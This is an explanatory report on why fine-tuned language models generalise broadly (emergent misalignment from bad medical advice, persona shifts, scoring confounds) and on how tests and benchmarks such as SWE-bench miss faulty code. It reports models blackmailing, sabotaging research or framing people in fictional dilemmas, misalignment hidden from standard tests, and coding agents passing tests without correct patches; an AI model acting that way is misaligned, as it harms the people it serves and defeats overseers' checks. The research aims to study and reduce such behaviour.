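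A chat model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones.

Researchers mixed the bad medical advice with examples of good advice on other subjects, but none of these mixtures produced a model that gave bad medical advice and behaved normally elsewhere. When bad medical advice made up a sixth of the mixture, the model still became misaligned in general. General misalignment reached zero only when the researchers diluted the bad advice 1:12, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

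What worked was a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel one in another field, such as finance, with a good and a bad answer. During training, the researchers measured the *KL divergence* between the fine-tuned model and the original on these examples. It is zero when the two models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions move apart. Training then minimised

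loss on the bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence in the other fields,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The narrow solution was therefore within the model's reach, but ordinary fine-tuning did not lead to it. The penalty made the difference by supplying information about subjects that the medical data left out.

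With a weaker penalty, some models scored 0 per cent on the general questions but became misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes from fine-tuning. These models had learned the general solution too weakly for it to show in their answers, so their score misleadingly matched that of the truly narrow models.

Training a model repeatedly on a handful of examples, about four in one setup, could also produce a narrow solution. But the solution was weak, and in some cases all the misaligned answers were in Mandarin.

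### A smaller change that fits better

Soligo and colleagues then compared narrow and general solutions in three setups. The simplest added a single vector, called a *steering vector*, to the model's activations at layer 24 of 48. The other two used *LoRA adapters* (small tables of extra weights), one of rank 1 and one of rank 32. A higher rank allows a more complicated change. All three setups kept the original weights fixed, so the norm of the added numbers measures how much fine-tuning changed the model.

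To measure efficiency, the researchers multiplied the added numbers by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice each time. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, which was still higher than the general solution's.

The general solution therefore has the smaller norm and fits the medical training data better, whereas the alternative weights in the first section's linear model fit their training data equally well.

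The test of stability added noise to the trained numbers. If x is the list of added numbers and y is a random list at right angles to it, the disturbed version is

x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y,

where ε sets the amount of noise. At every noise level, and in all three setups, the loss of the narrow solution rose more than that of the general one. The researchers also took narrow models, removed the penalty and continued training on the same medical data. The models reverted to the general solution.

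Surprisingly, a model that misbehaves everywhere fits bad medical advice better than one that misbehaves only on medical questions. The team tentatively suggests that this is because the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and the usual loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target answer) penalises its mistakes heavily.

Suppose a general model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.8 on every question. A narrow model gives it 0.9 on 95 of 100 questions, but only 0.01 on the five it fails to recognise as medical. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.86, but its average loss is 0.33, compared with 0.22 for the general model.

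Language models are good at recognising medical questions, which counts against this explanation. Some cases are borderline, such as jaw pain that might need a dentist, but nobody has shown that they account for the difference in loss. The penalty may also have raised the narrow models' loss, since a model trained to meet an additional demand usually does somewhat worse on the original one. That would weaken the comparison of losses, but the models still became misaligned in general when the penalty was removed and they were trained further on medical advice alone.

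### Outdated bird names

A model can also generalise broadly from narrow data without behaving badly. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for the name of a bird species and the assistant gives a name used in the 19th century but now obsolete. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. It described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said there were 38 US states, which was correct from 1876 to 1889.

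Related datasets had similar effects. When the researchers trained a model to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia, it behaved as if it were in Germany in the 1920s to 1940s. A model that learned to name only Israeli foods when asked for a dish gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

Betley and colleagues explain the bird result with Bayes' rule. For any hypothesis H about how the assistant behaves,

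weight of H after training ∝ weight of H before training × probability of the training data under H.

A modern assistant would almost never answer only with obsolete bird names, so the data are strong evidence against that hypothesis. Two other hypotheses fit the data well: an assistant with a 19th-century outlook on everything, and an assistant with that outlook only when the subject is birds. Both give the data the same probability, so training leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged, as with the two programs for copying binary numbers.

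The starting weights, which in a language model come from pretraining, therefore determine which of the two it learns. GPT-4.1 was pretrained on many texts with 19th-century speakers, and presumably on none whose speaker sounds 19th-century only when discussing birds. It probably has more internal machinery for the first kind of speaker, so fine-tuning can produce that voice with a smaller change to the weights. Training a LoRA adapter on only 208 examples is unlikely to build much new machinery.

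Pretraining acts as an inductive bias because fine-tuning starts from weights that already contain the results of all the earlier training. A function that looks complicated to a programmer, such as "answer as a Victorian would", can be a small change from those weights.

Betley and colleagues call their explanation speculative. They reached it after seeing the results, and they offer no general method for predicting how fine-tuning on a new dataset will change a model's behavior.

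Studies of model internals support part of the explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, depends on a set of activation directions that existed before fine-tuning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning and reported that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining.

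Researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning changes these shared parts. One explanation is that the model uses the narrow data to update a general estimate of who wrote it, and this estimate affects its answers on every subject. Another is that gradient descent makes whatever changes help with the narrow task, and some of these changes are along directions that also happen to control unrelated behaviour. Either way, the connection between the narrow task and the unrelated behaviour comes from earlier training.

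Even dry training data can have broad effects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned models on 200 economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers. They tested the models with 500 prompts on subjects from criminal justice to technology habits, and found political shifts far from economics. When they put a few slanted answers in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, the models' responses moved in the same direction but less far. The fine-tuned models seemed to take on particular personas that depended on details of the data, and did not become uniformly left-wing or right-wing.

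### Misalignment fades with distance

"Be bad at everything" simplifies what these models learn. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data, and that it weakens as questions become less similar to those data.

Researchers ran models on the training prompts before fine-tuning and averaged the activations to find the centre of the training data. Then they measured how far each of 822 other prompts was from that centre. After fine-tuning, GPT-5.4 scored the models' answers from 0 to 100 for evilness. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, so answers tended to be more evil when prompts were closer to the training data. For the same models without the harmful fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

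The learned function is therefore somewhere between the narrow and the general solution. It resembles the kernel predictor of a wide network, in which a training example affects some inputs more than others. But the correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the correlation from the layer where it was strongest.

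The form of the training data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote several datasets without changing their content. In one, they turned an assistant's fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos into the output of a short program. Training on code produced, on average, 52.5 per cent less misalignment than training on the same content written as advice or chat. The evaluation questions were ordinary chat, so the code data resembled them less.

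Li and colleagues also dispute a finding by Soligo and colleagues, who reported that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same direction in activation space. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets with similar formats. In Olmo, an open model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical directions. But the directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04.

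They then tried to repair the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing its own misalignment direction cut the share of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised the share to 15.3 per cent. If "the general solution" means a single internal change that every harmful dataset produces, these results are strong evidence against it.

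The case against an "evil persona" is less convincing. Li and colleagues instructed four ordinary models to act evil and found no consistent relation between distance and evilness. The correlation averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned versions of the same models. But the correlations for individual instructed models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. For Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 with fine-tuning, so the distance test does not separate the two in that model. A persona's strength could also vary with the subject, in which case misalignment would fade with distance too.

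Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied individual questions instead of groups. They used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in its alignment scores afterwards. The scores also correlated weakly (about 0.3) with those of the purely pretrained model, which had never been trained as an assistant. Pretraining therefore influences which questions get misaligned answers, but much of the variation has other causes, including the particular fine-tuning data.

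They also tested whether changing the learning rate schedule would lead a model trained on risky financial advice to a narrower solution. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on general questions at the same or lower training loss. This fits the view that the general solution is easier to reach, although they tried only a few schedules on one model and one dataset.

One result suggests that good examples can also make a model misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues built two datasets from human answers to chemistry questions, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Fine-tuning on either dataset made the model more misaligned in general, though the downvoted answers had a larger effect. Good chemistry answers cannot teach a model to be evil, but they may weaken what it learned when its developers trained it to be a safe assistant, a process known as *catastrophic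 forgetting*.

### Scores that depend on length

Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by asking a model a few open-ended questions many times and having another model grade the answers. The grades can depend on features unrelated to morality.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model first on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made it misaligned. In the second, about 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the third round did not bring it back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

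Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment, so the word "mirage" in their title fits this cure better than it fits the misalignment. They also looked for a sudden turn in the adapter's weights that earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misalignment. They saw a spike at about step 200, but the model's behaviour did not change at that point.

Researchers disagree about whether mixing harmless examples into the training data can prevent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement to the standard test, which uses short prompts. Longer prompts substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment in models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, so a remedy may look effective on short prompts when it isn't.

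Mixing harmless data with misaligned examples can also hide misalignment from a test. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a model trained on harmless recipes and a smaller share of poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it did give them when the conversation turned to fish or the sea. Test coverage therefore matters even when misaligned examples are a minority of the data.

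A model's overall rate of misaligned behaviour also doesn't show which kinds of misbehaviour it has learned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models on eight kinds and finds that two models with the same overall rate can differ greatly in how often they show each kind.

A more practical objection is that developers rarely train on such one-sided data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* reports that Minder and colleagues consider purely narrow datasets an unrealistic substitute for full training and recommend mixing in ordinary examples. This limits what the experiments imply about commercial models, but the experiments are still useful as evidence about bias, since a one-sided dataset is the simplest way to see which extension a model tends to learn when the data doesn't rule out the others.

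### When good behaviour carries over

Training a model to behave well often generalizes less easily than training it on bad advice seems to. Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The main test in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) places a model in fictional dilemmas where it can act on its own, with opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an opportunity in 22 per cent of cases. To study how training data affects this behaviour, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on different datasets and repeated the test.

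| Additional training data | Approximate size (tokens) | Misaligned actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model does not take the bait | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | 3 |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1 |

The examples behind the 15 per cent result all showed the right action in a scenario much like the test, yet the improvement was small. Examples in which the model also explained its reasons worked far better. Examples of the model advising users were the least similar to the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, but they achieved the same result as the largest set of similar dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers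 left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of misaligned actions was 19 per cent.

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning along with the right answers. In this report's terms, many functions are consistent with refusing to blackmail, including "behave well in stories like this one". Fewer are consistent with a full explanation of why blackmail is wrong, and those are more likely to apply elsewhere.

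Training on dilemmas similar to those in the main test reduced misalignment on that test but not on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with newer methods.

Here too, pretraining appears to shape behavior in situations that fine-tuning didn't cover. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, without the software tools models use when acting on their own. Kutasov and colleagues think the model therefore responded to the fictional dilemmas by drawing on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories, and much science fiction portrays AIs behaving badly. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario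 had a name other than Claude.

The researchers tested the idea by changing the material the model would fall back on. Before the assistant training, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. None of the stories targeted the situations in the test, but the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In further experiments, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

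Removing bad examples is often less effective than adding good ones. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini trained on another model's answers. The traits included confusion about the date and blackmail in a fictional test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with those of a different model removed the trait, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not. After deletion, the behaviour still depends on the remaining examples and the model's existing bias, while a replacement answer gives the model something else to learn. Engels and Nanda do not know which features of the remaining data carry the traits.

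## A program that passes its tests

A language model's errors are easier to count when it writes short programs than when it answers open-ended questions, which often have no single right answer. For a short program, the right answer is usually clear, and so is the number of inputs the tests leave out. Many different programs pass any finite set of tests, just as many functions fit any set of training examples.

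*Test coverage* here means the portion of a program's real-world inputs that its tests represent. Programmers also use "coverage" for the share of a program's lines that run during testing, which is a much weaker measure. A one-line function has full coverage in that sense after a single test.

### A midpoint that overflows

One such function finds the midpoint of two whole numbers as (low + high)/2, dropping any remainder. An ordinary integer in Java has 32 bits and can be at most 2,147,483,647. A larger sum *overflows*, wrapping round to the negative end of the range as if the computer had subtracted 2^32.

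Binary search uses this midpoint to look up a value in a sorted array. It compares the value with the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. Suppose the array has 1.6 billion elements, numbered from 0, and the value is in the upper half. The first midpoint, 799,999,999, is correct. The search continues with low = 800,000,000 and high = 1,599,999,999, but their sum is too large, so the midpoint comes out as −947,483,648. The program then stops with an error because no element has a negative number. The search still works for values in the lower half, so it fails for about half of all values.

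Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes how this error stayed for about nine years in the binary search he had written for Java's standard library, until it broke someone's program. The same error went unnoticed for two decades in a version that Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested in the textbook *Programming Pearls*. It can occur only in arrays with more than 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) elements, which were inconceivable when Bentley wrote the book but common by 2006 at Google, where Bloch worked.

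Two 32-bit inputs have 2^64 possible combinations, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 585 years. A million tests cover about 5 in every 10^14 of them.

However, this tiny fraction is a poor guide to whether the tests will find the error. The sum overflows for a quarter of all pairs of 32-bit integers, so 20 pairs drawn at random from the full range would miss the error only 0.3 per cent of the time. A billion tests that used only numbers between zero and a billion would always miss it.

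Bloch's first suggested correction is low + (high − low)/2, which works for binary search because positions in an array are never negative. It can fail as a general midpoint function, because high − low can overflow when high is a large positive number and low is a large negative one.

| low | high | True midpoint | (low + high)/2 | low + (high − low)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
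| 800,000,000 | 1,599,999,999 | 1,199,999,999 | −947,483,648 | 1,199,999,999 |
| −2,000,000,000 | 2,000,000,000 | 0 | 0 | −2,147,483,648 |

### What a run without failures establishes

Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs from some source, and a tester draws N inputs independently from that source. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all N pass with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). If p is 3/N or more, the probability that all N pass is at most e^(−3), or just under 5 per cent. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/N. For 300 tests the bound is 1 per cent, and for a million it is 3 in a million.

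The 95 per cent describes how often the method lets a bad program through. It does not mean that 95 per cent of passing programs are this reliable. If nearly all the programs a tester receives are bad, most of those that pass may be bad too.

The bound also assumes the programmer finished the program before the tester drew the inputs. If a coding agent revises its program until a fixed set of tests passes, the final run is no longer independent evidence. Choosing among many attempts causes a similar problem. A program with a failure rate of 1 per cent passes 300 random tests about 5 per cent of the time. If an agent writes 20 such programs that fail on different inputs, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent.

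Even a valid bound on the failure rate applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests. Suppose binary search passes a million tests on random arrays of up to a million elements. Its failure rate on such arrays is then below 3 in a million, with 95 per cent confidence, and is in fact zero. But it fails about half the time on arrays of 1.6 billion elements.

If a share q of the inputs in use are of a kind that the tests never include, and the rest resemble the tests, the bound on the overall failure rate becomes

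(1 − q)·3/N + q.

If q is 10 per cent, further tests of the old kind cannot bring this bound below 10 per cent. Including the new kind helps, even if only occasionally. If no input is more than R times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is below 3R/N, so a tester can make up for rare sampling by running more tests. This doesn't work for an input that the tests could never include, because R is then infinite.

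### Patches that pass and are still wrong

Early benchmarks for AI-written code used few tests. HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems that OpenAI released in 2021, had fewer than ten per problem on average. In 2023 Jiawei Liu and three colleagues released EvalPlus, which added about 80 times as many tests. They generated new inputs, partly by altering existing ones, and compared each program's outputs with those of a reference solution. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4 to 76.2 per cent, so about one in seven of its programs that passed the original tests was wrong.

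Later benchmarks use real software projects. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the project's code and a user's description of a fault, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests then check whether the fault is gone and other functions still work.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original programmers changed along with their fix. They cite Wang and colleagues, who ran the projects' full test suites and found that some patches that passed the benchmark had broken something else. Even the full suites may miss faults that a patch introduces.

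METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches. Maintainers decide which changes to accept, or *merge*, into a project. The four reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have declined to merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

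To measure that inconsistency, METR included 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 per cent becomes 50 per cent. After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores.

Some rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. The models had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

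### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, and in 18.8 per cent they checked functions that the description did not mention.

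In one problem, a user wants a tool that draws diagrams of Python code to also read type hints, which are notes about what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests load a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. Another problem comes from a human patch that fixed three faults in a mathematical function, `nthroot_mod`. The tests cover all three faults, though the description mentions only one.

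The 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a model often failed them. Even if the other 362 have no flaws, about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full benchmark, are flawed. Brand and Denain had estimated that share at 5 to 10 per cent in 2025, after finding 14 invalid problems among 40 that none of five leading systems could solve. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* repeats their estimate, although the research group now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

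METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of them. With so small a sample, the true rate could still be 15 per cent. The two studies also measured different things, because a patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong.

Models can score highly even when some tests are unfair. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a top score of 97 per cent in September 2026, for Claude Opus 5, which means about 15 failures in 500. OpenAI's audit counted about 49 problems whose tests demand a particular way of writing the solution, so the model must have passed at least 34 of them. It could have guessed what the tests required, inferred it from the project's habits, or memorised the published fix. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for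 some problems. GPT-5.2's reasoning on one problem included a setting from a later version of the software, `edit_only`, which the tests required but the description did not.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Human reviewers judged that the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes pass, while AI agents supervised by a researcher judged this to be the main problem in 4.1 per cent. Both figures may be too low, because a test that is too weak produces a pass, and people have less reason to investigate a pass than a failure.

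Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured the effect of these hidden requirements. Of the 98 graded tasks in the SWE-Milestone benchmark, 25 had a test that depended on a name or file location that an agent could not infer. Groups of tests with such a dependency failed in 80.6 per cent of runs, compared with 48.4 per cent for similar groups without one. Removing the affected tests left the ranking of the agents largely unchanged, but scores within individual projects shifted.

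Ding also examined four other benchmarks. The problem affected a third or more of the tasks in benchmarks that used release notes or summaries by a language model as descriptions, and almost none in those where people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. More tests are therefore not always better. EvalPlus could safely add thousands of tests because the problems specified what each function should return. When a fault is loosely described, each extra test may require something that a correct patch has no reason to do.

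### How FrontierCode grades patches

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to reduce both kinds of error. Their employer, Cognition, makes the coding agent Devin. Open-source maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote the criteria for patches to their own projects. Some criteria are *blockers*, and a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed any of these. Such a patch scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

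Ordinary tests check whether the patch works, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. Three further methods address specific weaknesses of ordinary tests:

- A language model adapts the hidden tests to the names and messages in the patch, so that a correct solution does not fail for calling its function something else.
- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they must fail. A test that passes there cannot detect the fault.
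- Limits on which files a patch may change, and by how much, penalise unnecessary edits.

Each task's author also tries to write a wrong patch that meets the criteria, and then a correct but unusual one that fails them. Lu and colleagues report an 81 per cent improvement in accuracy. They describe it in one place as fewer wrong patches accepted than in SWE-Bench Pro, and in another as fewer errors of both kinds than in other leading benchmarks, so it is unclear how much each kind of error fell.

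In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. For warnings of several lines, it used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the program's current output can distinguish this version from the one the maintainer wanted. Their output would differ only if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages.

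Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a new version with 43 per cent more blockers and larger tasks from more projects. The new version puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the request leaves out but a careful programmer would infer from the code. For example, if the same fault occurs in two places and the user reports only one, the agent should fix both. The agent has the information it needs to infer these requirements, unlike the hidden names in SWE-bench Verified.

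Scores fell for every model that Cognition reported on both versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 (%) | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 |

SWE-2 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored less than 5 points apart on version 1.1 and almost 22 points apart on version 2.0. The harder test revealed differences that were not visible in the earlier scores, as stress tests did for models that tied on ordinary data. Because both the tasks and the grading criteria changed, it is unclear how much of the wider gap came from stricter grading and how much from harder tasks.

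FrontierCode also has weaknesses. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had merged, so a maintainer's judgement is a noisy standard. A language model that grades readability is also a learned function with biases. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the previous version "Not enough info".

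### Random tests, properties and proofs

One failing case shows that a program is wrong, but showing that it is right takes either a test of every input or an argument. A quiz in Communications of the ACM gave readers a series of binary search programs. They could refute each earlier version with a single case, but had to work out why the sixth was correct.

Randomly generated tests are an easy way to cover more inputs if there is a reference program to compare with, but they tend to miss rare cases. A midpoint function that is wrong only when its two inputs are equal fails on one pair in 4.3 billion, and a million uniformly random tests would have about a 0.02 per cent chance of finding the fault. A better generator repeats values on purpose and includes extremes such as zero and the largest integer. A few tests at such boundaries can be more informative than many elsewhere, as can a few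 measurements just outside a training interval.

*Property-based testing* checks every output against rules instead of a reference program. The programmer writes the rules, and a tool generates inputs in search of a violation. Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularized the method with QuickCheck, a tool they released in 2000. For example, a midpoint must never be below low or above high, and the result −947,483,648 breaks this rule. A function that always returns low obeys it, so the programmer needs a second rule that the distances from the midpoint to the two ends differ by at most 1. Together the rules allow only the true midpoint, rounded up or down.

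The rules apply to every input, but the tool checks them only on the inputs it generates. If it tests binary search on arrays of up to a hundred elements, the midpoint calculation will never overflow.

In a *machine-checked proof*, a computer verifies every step of an argument that the program meets a written specification. Such a proof covers all the inputs in the specification, including those nobody thought to test. Bentley's proof of binary search was not checked this way. It assumed that the program sets the midpoint to the average of the two positions, which is true of ordinary whole numbers but not of 32-bit ones. A proof checker with the correct rules for 32-bit arithmetic would have rejected that step. The programmer would then have had to change the line or state that arrays may have at most 2^30 elements.

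| Method | Inputs covered | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written tests | Those the programmer thought of | The right answer for each | Everything else |
| Generated random tests | A sample from the generator's range | A reference program | Rare cases, and inputs outside the range |
| Property-based tests | A sample from the generator's range | Rules for correct outputs | The same, and errors that obey the rules |
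| Machine-checked proof | All inputs named in the specification | A formal specification and a proof | Errors in the specification |

A mistaken specification can make a proof worthless. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Similarly, a patch for the `nthroot_mod` problem could be proved to do what the description asks and still leave the other two faults in place, because the description does not mention them.

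The specification also has to describe the programming language correctly. Bloch's original correction for C added the two positions as signed numbers and then treated the sum as unsigned, which gives the right midpoint on most machines. He changed it in 2008 after Antoine Trux pointed out that the C standard leaves the result undefined when a signed sum overflows. The original correction could have been proved correct from a description of how most machines add, but not from the C standard.
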